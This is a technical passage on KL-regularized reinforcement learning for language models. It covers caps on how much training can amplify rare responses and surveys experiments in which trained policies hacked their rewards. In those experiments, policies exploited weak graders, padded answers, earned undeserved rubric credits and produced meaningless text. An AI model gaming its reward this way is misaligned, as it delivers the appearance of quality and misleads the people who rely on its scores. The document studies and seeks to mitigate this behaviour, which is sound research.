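Small groups do give a finite limit. With the ordinary KL divergence as the penalty, Vojnovic and Yun's final policy is the reference policy tilted by each response's average standardized reward, which lies between −√(G−1) and √(G−1). The density ratio is then at most exp(2√(G−1)/β). For G = 8 and β = 0.04, which they give as the default in Hugging Face's library at the time, this is about 3×10⁵⁷. For groups of two, they note that the better response always gets a standardized reward of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the ranking matters. This is equivalent to ranking against the current policy with β halved, which caps the density ratio at (β/2)(exp(2/β) − 1), or about 10²⁰ at the same β.

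### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a grader that gives only 0 or 1, all of these quantities have simple formulas. Let p_pass be the probability that a response from the reference policy passes. Without standardization, Z is p_pass·exp(1/β) + 1 − p_pass, and the density ratio of every passing response is

1/(p_pass + (1 − p_pass)·exp(−1/β)) ≤ min(exp(1/β), 1/p_pass).

The exact ratio is never less than half of this cap. The two limits are equal when p_pass is exp(−1/β), which is 4.5×10⁻⁵ at β = 0.1 and 1.4×10⁻¹¹ at β = 0.04. Above that pass rate, 1/p_pass is the smaller limit, and making β smaller barely changes the optimum. Below it, exp(1/β) is the smaller limit, and it keeps a cheat rare when nothing else passes.

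A quantile reward gives lower ratios because a passing response earns 1 and a failing one earns 1 − p_pass, a gap of only p_pass. At β = 0.005, the density ratio of a passing response is at most about 32 for any p_pass. If one response in a million passes, the optimum is almost identical to the reference policy.

Standardizing within groups has the opposite effect. Bay and Yearick explain that, in large groups, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective from the pass rate p to 2·arcsin(√p). The new objective's slope is 1/√(p(1−p)), so a small gain in the pass rate counts for more when p is close to 0 or 1.

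Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the resulting optimum explicitly, for the ordinary KL penalty and without the clipping that GRPO applies to its updates. Each round of training takes the pass rate p_prev of the previous policy and computes a new optimum relative to the original reference policy. The odds of passing are the reference policy's odds multiplied by

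exp(1/(β·√(p_prev(1 − p_prev) + ε))),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without standardization the factor would be exp(1/β). The square root is never much more than one half, so standardization at least doubles the exponent, apart from the effect of ε. At a previous pass rate of 1% the exponent is about ten times larger, and at one in a million, with ε = 10⁻⁵, it is about 300 times larger. The cap becomes the smaller of this new factor and 1/p_pass. The limit of 1/p_pass survives because all passing responses still have the same reward.

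Mroueh also proves that if the pass rate settles, it ends above the reference policy's. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least about 5×10⁸, so the pass rate on a question that the reference policy solves once in a thousand tries would rise to nearly 100%. Mroueh trained a small Qwen model at this β on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its average pass rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. This is a weak test of the formula because the model had not trained on those questions. The pass rate quickly reached 100% on some of them, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on those that the reference policy never solved.

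The usual GRPO penalty also weakens the limit. Vojnovic and Yun show that when training settles, this penalty acts like the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, KL(π_ref‖π). The ratio of the final policy to the reference policy is then 1/(1 − a/β) rather than an exponential tilt, where a is the amount by which a response's average standardized reward exceeds the policy's average. In large groups with a pass-or-fail grader, the final pass rate is at least 1/(1 + β²) for any nonzero reference pass rate, which is 99.8% at β = 0.04.

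Their equation also implies that the range bound doesn't hold under this penalty when the reward isn't standardized. With a plain reward of 0 or 1 and large groups, the final pass rate is at least 1 − β. The limit exp(R/β) therefore requires a bounded reward and a penalty with the same gradient as the ordinary KL divergence, such as the corrected one in DeepSeek-V3.2.

The next table compares these cases for a cheat with a base rate of one in a million when nothing else passes the grader. It assumes β = 0.1 and large groups.

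| Reward and penalty | Final probability of the cheat |
|---|---|
| Quantile reward, KL penalty | 0.0001% |
| 0 or 1, KL penalty | 2.2% |
| 0 or 1, usual GRPO penalty | 90% |
| Standardized, usual GRPO penalty | 99% |
| Standardized, KL penalty, as in Mroueh | above 99.9% |

A real run would rarely get near the last three figures from such a start, because only about one in 60,000 groups of 16 would include the cheat, and a group in which every response fails provides no reward signal. A cheat that begins at one in a thousand would appear in about one group in 60. If the reference policy often passes honestly, the 1/p_pass limit keeps the cheat rare in all five cases.

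## Does a trained model inherit the limit?

The caps so far apply to π*, the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective. The trained model is a different policy, because training makes a finite number of noisy updates, often with a penalty that differs from the one in the formula.

### What a near-optimal policy can do

As the derivation of the optimum showed, every policy π falls short of the best possible value by

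J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

A policy that scores within ε of the best possible value therefore has a KL divergence of at most ε/β nats from π*. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* proves the same identity for whole sequences of actions in a random environment. The identity doesn't limit the density ratio between π and π*, so rare events are limited only by the KL divergence, which gives a much weaker bound.

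Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.005, and training ends 0.01 below the optimum. The trained policy then has a KL divergence of 2 nats from π*. If π* produces some harm with probability 10⁻⁵, a policy at that distance can produce it up to 22% of the time. The table gives the worst case for smaller shortfalls.

| Shortfall ε | KL from π*, in nats | Largest probability of a harm that π* produces 0.001% of the time |
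|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 2.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.002 | 0.06% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 | 0.012% |

Training would have to come within a millionth of the optimum to guarantee that harm stays within ten times its rate under π*. Ordinary evaluation is far too imprecise to confirm that. With 1,000 test prompts and a pass rate of one half, the average reward alone has a standard error of 0.016.

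The shortfall is also an average over prompts, so a few prompts can account for all of it. A policy that always commits the harm can be as close to π* as log(10⁵) = 11.5 nats, which gives it a shortfall of 0.058. A policy with an average shortfall of 0.01 could therefore do harm every time on 17% of prompts and match π* on the rest.

Saturated rewards make very different policies score almost the same. Responses at the ceiling all get the same reward, so the scores of policies that give only those responses differ only by the KL penalty, which is β per nat of divergence from the reference policy. Suppose β = 0.0001 and the reference policy gives each token of a 500-token response at the ceiling probability one half. A policy that always gives this exact response is 347 nats from the reference, so its penalty is 0.035 and its score is at most 0.035 below the optimum.

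### Whether training gets close

A run that has stopped improving may still be far from the optimum. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a prompt on which the starting model gives a best possible response at least one time in six. They apply REINFORCE, the basic gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, with exact gradients. With a KL penalty of any strength, or with no penalty, the probability of a best response falls to nearly zero while the average reward rises. Progress then stalls because the policy almost never produces the responses it should learn from.

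The ceiling-mass cap doesn't apply at such a plateau, even though it looks like convergence, because the policy has lost most of the good responses that would share the ceiling with harmful ones. Huang and colleagues expect the same failure in real training because their example is so simple, but their evidence is a simulation and a proof about a constructed case.

They also prove that the trained model inherits a cap in one setting. The policy is a softmax over a linear function of fixed features, the reward is linear in the same features, and B is an upper bound on the reward implied by the sizes of the features and weights. If β equals B, no policy during a round of training gives any response more than e⁸, or about 3,000, times its probability under that round's reference. The exact optimum has a cap of e, or about 2.7, at the same β. For a grader that gives 0 or 1, B is at least 1, so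 β must be at least 1, which is 200 times the coefficient that Fu and colleagues used.

At very small β, a run usually ends well before the policy reaches the tilted distribution π*. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, note that a factor such as e¹⁰⁰⁰, at β = 0.001, describes an idealized target, not how fast an optimizer reaches it. Stopping early tends to leave the model closer to the reference, which probably keeps many rare harms below their rate under π*, but it doesn't bound the probability of any particular response.

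### Repeated rounds of training

Some developers replace the reference with the latest policy and continue training. If every round reaches its optimum, and the reward and β stay the same, the policy after N rounds is

π_N(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(N·r(y)/β),

where π_ref is the first reference. This is the optimum of a single round at β/N, as both Huang and colleagues and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show. The exponent in the range bound grows N-fold. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the range bound of one round at 0.01, which is 3×10⁴³ instead of 22,000.

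A fixed clip threshold avoids this growth, because the cap of 1/q relative to the first reference doesn't depend on β. If the developer re-estimates the threshold from each new reference, the caps multiply. With a cap of 44 per round, three rounds can raise the probability of a harm by a factor of about 85,000, from one in a million to 8.5%. Clipping to a running mean and standard deviation has a similar effect without any explicit reset.

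Rank-based rewards also depend on whose responses the developer ranks against. The table assumes β = 0.005 and that every round reaches its optimum.

| Reward | Cap after one round | Three rounds, using the first reference's scores throughout | Three rounds, using each new reference's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped at the top 2.3% | 44 | 44 | 85,000 |
| Quantile | 200 | 600 | 8 million |
| Logarithm of the quantile | 201 | 601 | 8.1 million |

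The last row follows from the link with best-of-N sampling. Choosing the best of 201 responses, each of which is already the best of 201, is the same as choosing the best of 201² responses. A developer who resets the reference can avoid most of this growth by saving the scores of the first reference policy's responses and computing every threshold and rank from those scores.

Several recent training recipes reset the reference policy. Besides the first stage of DeepSeek-R1, Huang and colleagues list ProRL. They also show that the squared-loss methods behind the 2025 Kimi models implicitly penalize departure from the latest policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically resets both the reference and the optimizer's internal state, because otherwise the KL term comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets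 the reference late in training, when the model must reason almost entirely in the target language. Removing both the reset and the KL penalty lowered performance substantially.

Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues test whether the exact optimum predicts what training produces. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and judged the results with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. A Pythia model with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62% of the time with a fixed reference model and 78% with resets. Since resets have the same optimum as a smaller β, they also tried smaller values of β with a fixed reference, but none matched the resets. Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum therefore produced models of different quality, so they can't both have reached it. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to resets steering training toward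 flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. On a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, resets did about as well as a fixed reference for two model sizes and worse for the third.

Errors also accumulate over rounds. Huang and colleagues guarantee that, on most prompts, the policy keeps giving best responses at least half as often as the original model, provided each round ends close enough to its own optimum. For ten rounds and a base model that needs ten tries on average to produce a best response, "close enough" means a KL divergence of at most 5×10⁻⁶ nats. This condition may not be necessary, but it is far stricter than anything developers check.

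### The penalty in the code

Several recent recipes besides the β = 0 runs mentioned earlier have no KL penalty, so none of the caps applies to them. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

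These recipes instead restrain how far each update moves the model from the policy that generated the training data. Jia and colleagues note that PPO-style clipping puts no hard bound on how much an update changes the odds between two responses. Even if clipping did cap the increase in a response's probability at 20% per update, a hundred updates could multiply that probability by 83 million. Lambert also describes evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model in KL divergence even without a penalty. That may protect common behaviours, but a rare behaviour can become many times more likely while the KL divergence stays small.

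Other runs include a KL penalty whose gradient is wrong. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. Automatic differentiation of a KL estimate in the loss captures only the first effect. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) identifies this mistake in several open-source releases. When the estimate is the plain log-ratio, the gradient from the first effect averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so the penalty only adds noise.

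*A Comedy of Estimators* compares four versions of the KL penalty in training runs. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, and training was stable. Putting the log-ratio in the loss instead made several runs unstable. Subtracting GRPO's estimator from the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β tested. Putting that estimator in the loss, as GRPO does, was stable, though at each token it follows the reversed KL divergence described earlier.

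The reversed divergence gives almost no protection against rare harms. If a response is treated as a single choice and training raises the probability of a harm from one in a million to 9.5%, the ordinary KL divergence is 1 nat. The reversed one is only 0.1 nats, and it stays at 0.1 nats however rare the harm was originally. Using the correct gradient need not lower performance. For a Qwen model trained on mathematics at β = 0.05, the correct gradient improved scores by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, relative to GRPO's version. When the training responses come from an older copy of the policy, as in many large runs, none of the four versions has the correct gradient.

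Another mismatch arises when developers clip the log-ratio inside the penalty to between −τ and τ to keep a few extreme responses from destabilizing training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective measured on a sample and the true one. The bound consists of sampling error, reward-model error and clipping error. The clipping error is at most β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratios, and more data doesn't reduce it.

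The reward-model part also depends on the density ratio. On a fixed set of prompts, the model's root-mean-square error on reference responses grows by at most a factor of the square root of the average density ratio under the trained policy, so a density-ratio cap of 44 would limit the growth to a factor of 6.6.

Tang and colleagues recommend choosing τ to balance noise against clipping error. With 10,000 prompts, eight responses to each and 95% confidence, their rule clips the largest 4% of log-ratios. This may be sensible for estimating the average objective, but a cap on rare harms depends on penalizing those extreme responses in full.

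In the earlier example, β = 0.1 and only a harmful response with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy earns a reward of 1. With the exact penalty, the optimal policy gives that response 2.2% of the time. A policy that always gave it would incur a penalty of 0.1·log(10⁶) = 1.38 and score −0.38, which is worse than the reference policy's score of almost zero. If the code clips log-ratios to ±5, the same policy incurs a penalty of only 0.5 and scores 0.5. The response's penalty stops rising once it is 148 times as likely as under the reference policy, so with clipping the optimal policy gives it more than 99% of the time.

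### Rewards at every step

The cap depends on the range of the summed reward. In text generation, or any other environment without randomness, a reward range of R at each of T steps gives a cap of exp(T·R/β). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 22,000 for one step and 7×10⁸⁶ for twenty. Clipping the summed reward to a range of R, instead of clipping each step's reward, restores the single-step cap in these environments.

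In random environments even this larger cap can fail. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* proves a weaker limit for tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 and an effective horizon H, which is roughly the number of steps that count. Rearranged, it says that an event with probability p under the reference has probability at most

(exp(2.75·H/β)·p)^(1/(1 + 6H/β))

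under the optimum. If H/β is 1, a one-in-a-million event can reach 21% under this bound, against 2.7 in a million under the cap for a fixed number of steps without randomness. The constants are probably loose, but when β is at least H, the chains of states mentioned earlier rule out any cap that is a fixed multiple of p.

### What a developer can measure

A developer can compute the log-ratio of any response by scoring its tokens under both the trained model and the reference and adding up the differences. Lambert gives a few lines of code for this. At the exact optimum, the quantity

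r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

has the same value, β·log Z, for every response to a prompt. If it varies across sampled responses, the model isn't at the optimum. Jia and colleagues track a related statistic during training: for each prompt they take the sampled responses with the highest and lowest advantage (reward relative to the group) and measure how much an update changes the log-odds between them.

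The quantile reward allows a stronger check because Matrenok and colleagues give its normalizer exactly. At β = 0.005, β·log Z is 0.9735, so a developer can average the quantity above over the trained model's responses and see how far the result falls below 0.9735. The cap of 200 also means that no log-ratio should exceed 5.3, so a single response with a higher log-ratio would show that the trained model has broken the cap.

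These checks can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose π* produces a harm once in a million responses and the trained model, which otherwise matches π*, produces it once in a thousand. The model then falls only 3×10⁻⁵ short of the optimum. A sample of 300 responses has a 74% chance of containing no harmful response, in which case the measured shortfall is close to zero. If 10,000 responses contain no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm's rate is still 3 in 10,000. Seeing a one-in-a-million harm at least once with 95% probability takes about three million responses to the same prompt.

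Sampling from the reference policy is no better at finding violations of a cap, and the largest violations are the hardest to find. Responses that became more than M times as likely after training must have made up less than 1/M of the reference policy's output, because their total probability after training can't exceed one.

Harmful responses written in advance can be scored under both models without sampling. The scores can show that a text has become 100,000 times as likely, even if the trained model would still almost never produce it. But the same harm can be worded in many ways with different log-ratios, and the method tests only harms that someone has thought to write down.

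## Do bounded rewards reduce reward hacking in experiments?

Violations of a cap are hard to detect directly, so experiments on bounded rewards track two averages that are easier to measure during training: the proxy reward, and response quality as scored by a judge not used in training. Reward hacking then means that the proxy reward rises while judged quality stays flat or falls. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition and reports that quality usually rises at first, then falls as the policy moves away from the reference. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise, and a bias, such as one toward long or flattering answers. Hacking begins when training increases the bias instead of the quality.

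Reward hacking still occurs in recent work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing on a preference reward model. The scores it gave rose continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined.

Experiments of this kind test whether a bounded reward protects ordinary quality, not whether it keeps rare harms rare.

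### Nine rewards at the same penalty

Fu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback Binarized and used the result as both the starting point for PPO and the reference policy. A reward model trained on the same data scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test pairs. They then ran PPO once for each way of computing the reward, with β = 0.005 and a single pass over the training prompts.

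DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions, and graded them out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The length-controlled win rate in the table corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers, and a rate of 50% means parity with the starting model.

| Reward | Bounded? | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
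|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| PAR (centered sigmoid) | yes | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |
| Min-max scaling | yes | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| WARM | no | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Log-sigmoid | above only | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Raw reward | no | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardization | no | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Running clip | yes, but the limits move | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
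| ODIN reward model | no | 0.0% | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Regularized reward model | no | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1,868 |

WARM averages the weights of several reward models, here five. ODIN's reward model is designed to separate quality from length so that the policy trains on quality alone, but in this comparison the policy trained with ODIN produced the longest answers.

A win rate near zero means the policy has stopped giving usable answers. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on raw rewards produced ornate technical phrases with almost no meaning. Another, trained on a different dataset, was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It praised the beaches at length but gave no prices.

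In this experiment, bounding the reward was neither sufficient nor necessary to avoid collapse. The model trained with the running clip lost every comparison, even though the clip bounds the reward at any given moment. The model trained with WARM, which puts no bound on the reward, beat the starting model.

Fu and colleagues also continued the three best runs for a second epoch. Win rates fell for min-max scaling and WARM but held up for PAR. In separate two-epoch runs, capping the raw reward at 5 reduced hacking, and so did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1.

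### Why the bounded methods differed

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's advantage mainly to the value function, or critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward still to come from a partly written response. The policy learns from the gap between this prediction and the reward that follows. They argue that very large rewards make returns vary more, so the critic predicts them poorly, and its errors lead to updates that are too large. The critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with raw rewards, which supports the link they draw between large rewards and poor predictions.

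Their theorem adds little support because its bound is so loose. It bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. At the γ of 0.999 that they used, the bound is one million. A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. Ignoring the KL penalty, a single final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

Critic errors also don't easily explain why standardization failed completely, since it keeps the variance of the rewards near one. The PPO code also rescales the policy's learning signal within each batch, so multiplying every reward and penalty by a constant wouldn't by itself make the policy's updates larger. Both points are inferences from the method's description, but they suggest that critic errors are only part of the explanation.

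The running clip probably failed partly because its limits rise with the policy's scores. The contrast with the fixed ceiling of 5 supports this, although that run also differed in having no lower limit.

Another likely factor is the size of the reward relative to β. PAR and min-max scaling both have R/β = 200. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the running clip has a range of 4 and R/β = 800. The caps exp(200) and exp(800) are both far too large to matter, so this difference can't affect the results through the range bound, but it can still change the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty.

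That pull depends on the slope of the transformation. Near a given score, a transformation f with slope f′ turns a small difference d in the raw score into about f′·d. The optimal policy then distinguishes between responses near that score as it would with raw rewards and a penalty coefficient of β/f′. The next table gives this effective coefficient for scores 3 and 6 points above the reference policy's mean. It assumes a standard deviation of 2, a 12-point span of scores in the run, and a single reference reward for PAR, at the mean.

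| Reward | Effective β at +3 | Effective β at +6 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| Running clip, inside the band | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0% |
| Standardization | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.018 | 0.26 | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling | 0.06 | 0.06 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0.11 | 2.0 | 70.8% |

At 3 points above the mean, the three methods with the weakest effective penalty collapsed, and the other three finished in order of effective β. This calculation is an inference, not a measurement by Fu and colleagues, and the exact order depends on the assumptions. With ten spread-out reference rewards, PAR's default, the figure for PAR at +3 falls to about 0.06, about the same as for min-max scaling. At +6, the log-sigmoid would rank above min-max scaling.

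A steep sigmoid shifted to the right gives some independent evidence that the slope of the reward where the policy's scores lie may matter more for average quality than the cap does. Under the earlier assumptions, the sigmoid's density-ratio cap is about 600, close to PAR's 700, but its effective β at +3 is only 0.007, and Fu and colleagues saw hacking late in that run. Training on raw rewards at β between 0.06 and 0.1 and scoring the result on the same benchmarks would test whether the slope matters more. The run at β = 0.1 is a partial test. It improved the win rate on the test set, but the benchmark results don't include it.

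### Other models and training algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw rewards on four base models, using the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Besides PPO and GRPO, they used A2C (advantage actor-critic), which has a critic like PPO's but doesn't clip its policy updates. The percentages are win rates against each starting model.

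| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | raw reward hacked; PAR kept improving | raw fell to 40%; PAR stayed near 74% | both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | raw fell to 0%; PAR stable | raw fell from about 50% to 0%; PAR rose modestly | mild late hacking with both |
| Llama3.1-8B | raw collapsed; PAR stayed above 60% | both stable | raw fell from 68% to 52%; PAR ended near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | both improved | both stable, with little gain | raw reached 84%, PAR 81% |

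Several of these failures had two stages. In the A2C run on Gemma2-2B, the raw proxy reward first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is reward hacking. The proxy reward then dropped to about 1.7 and the win rate fell further. A policy with a falling proxy reward is no longer exploiting the reward model, so the second stage looks like a breakdown of the training algorithm, which fits the critic account well. Part of PAR's benefit therefore comes from preventing collapse rather than hacking.

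PAR has a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as support for their account. But GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. The first set of experiments used groups of five, in which no standardized reward can exceed 2, with or without PAR. GRPO therefore removes much of PAR's effect on the balance between reward and penalty, so the smaller effect is equally consistent with the effective-β explanation.

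To check the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of responses from the PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B. Counting ties as half, they preferred the trained model in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, and the judge preferred it in 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with the judge on about 75%. This suggests the judge's average is reasonable, but the sample contained no responses from raw-reward training, so it doesn't test the comparison between the two rewards.

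Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint, so a developer who stopped raw-reward training at the right moment would get a model of similar quality. The gap between 70.8% and 0.1% mostly reflects how far each run had deteriorated by the end of the epoch. PAR's practical advantage is that the stopping point matters less. They also found that DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, already performs well on such data, reaching about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, well above either GRPO run.

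### What the 2024 experiments found

The poor result for the log-sigmoid seems to contradict the experiments that introduced it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO for 20,000 steps, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They evaluated the results with a much larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model. In both evaluations, the log-sigmoid did better than raw rewards at every level of KL divergence from the reference policy.

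Models trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and models trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both shortcuts were much less common with the transformed reward. At a similar KL divergence, the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores.

The penalty coefficient probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' helpfulness runs with the log-sigmoid used β between about 0.02 and 0.14, which is 4 to 28 times the 0.005 used in the later comparison. At its reference, the 85th percentile, the log-sigmoid has half the slope of the raw reward, so the effective β there was only 0.01 in the later comparison, and it was lower still for worse responses. The later result is therefore stronger evidence that the log-sigmoid needs a larger penalty than it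 is evidence that the log-sigmoid doesn't work. The log-sigmoid's results also differed between the two benchmarks, since its MT-Bench score of 4.82 was above the starting model's 4.56.

The older experiments, by Wang and colleagues, control better for KL divergence than those by Fu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues used the same β for every reward, so the rewards that compress the scores most also had the strongest effective penalty. Wang and colleagues varied β for each reward and compared models at the same KL divergence. Their log-sigmoid models still did better, which suggests that the shape of the reward helps beyond its effect on how far the policy moves. However, the evidence comes from small models and automatic judges.

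*ODIN*, also from 2024, tested clipping rewards at fixed limits. It trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and plotted GPT-4's judgments against answer length, since a policy can win comparisons just by writing more. Without clipping, a larger β kept answers short but also lowered the win score, while β mattered much less once rewards were clipped. Some thresholds scored higher than no clipping when answers were about as long as the starting model's, but a tight limit of ±1 hindered learning in runs with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic.

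*ODIN* therefore recommends tuning the threshold carefully. Together with Fu and colleagues' fixed-ceiling run, its results suggest that fixed limits can reduce hacking, and that the zero for the running clip shouldn't count against clipping in general. Fu and colleagues didn't test a fixed two-sided clip on the same benchmarks, so how it would rank against their other methods is unknown.

### Hacking a reward that was bounded from the start

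Some rewards need no transformation because they are bounded by design. In rubric-based training, each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, and a language model checks which ones a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so it lies between 0 and 1. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with such rewards on medical and science questions, using GRPO with β = 0.01.

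With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the score from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. On medical questions, the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% over the checkpoints. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

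A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the share of rejected credits at roughly 15–21% on medical questions, with no upward trend. But the rubric was incomplete. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they judged with the rubric, and preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Its responses became 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this analysis is correlational, and they did only one training run per configuration.

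Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed the same divergence when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on the hard part of HealthBench. They graded every checkpoint with the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

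By then the reward on the training prompts was about 98% of its maximum, so the policy could gain little more reward, but quality fell anyway. Many late responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by randomly removing 30% or 50% of the reward's criteria at each step. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's average score for the 8B model was up to 2 points higher on medical questions and up to 7 points higher on science questions than without this change. The reward still ranged from 0 to 1, so the improvement came from changing what it measured, not from a tighter bound.

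These results are consistent with the theory, because a density-ratio cap restrains only behaviours that are rare under the reference policy. Overclaiming was common before training. On answers from the untrained Qwen2.5 model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria. The medical rubrics in Yang and colleagues' training data average about 30 criteria, so at the same error rate a typical answer would receive about three undeserved credits before training. The same reasoning applies to verbosity. If 5% of the reference policy's answers are three times the usual length, a cap of 20 allows all of the trained model's answers to be that long.

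These experiments also don't test the cap directly. The range bound is exp(100) for Mahmoud and colleagues' settings, and GRPO's standardization and its usual penalty would weaken even that bound. A cap small enough to matter might still have prevented the most extreme results. Late in training without dropout, every response to the science questions ran to the length limit. If the starting model did this once in 10,000 responses, a cap of 44 would have kept the rate below 0.5%. The meaningless technical phrases in Fu and colleagues' raw-reward run were probably also rare in the starting model, so a small enough cap would have limited them too.

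## What do these transformations cost?

A cap small enough to prevent such extreme results also discards some of the differences between scores. A lower clipping threshold, or a curve that flattens sooner, discards more of them. If those differences reflect real quality, the optimal policy gives worse answers than it could have. Where the reward is flat, the training algorithm also has little to learn from.

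### The price in reward

An increasing transformation can reverse the order of two policies, even though it never reverses the order of two responses. Suppose a steady policy always gives answers that score 2, while an uneven policy gives answers that score 1 and 5 equally often. The uneven policy has the higher average raw score, 3. If a developer clips the scores at 2, the uneven policy's average falls to 1.5, below the steady policy's. A sigmoid also gives less weight to improvements in scores that are already high. Raising a centered score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03.

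In the standard normal example, with a clip at 2 and β close to zero, the optimal policy samples from the top 2.28% of the reference policy's responses. Its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/0.0228) = 3.78 nats, and its mean unclipped reward is 2.37. Tilting by the raw reward reaches the same divergence at β = 0.364, with a mean of √(2 × 3.78) = 2.75, the highest possible at that divergence. Clipping therefore gives up 14% of the mean reward, but it keeps any response from becoming more than 44 times as likely as under the reference policy. Responses that score above 5 make up 1.2% of the raw tilt's output and 0.0013% of the clipped policy's.

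A tighter cap costs proportionally more.

| Share of responses at the ceiling | Cap | KL, in nats | Mean reward, top slice | Mean reward, raw tilt at the same KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 32% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 18% |
| 2.28% | 44 | 3.78 | 2.37 | 2.75 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.37 | 3.72 | 9% |

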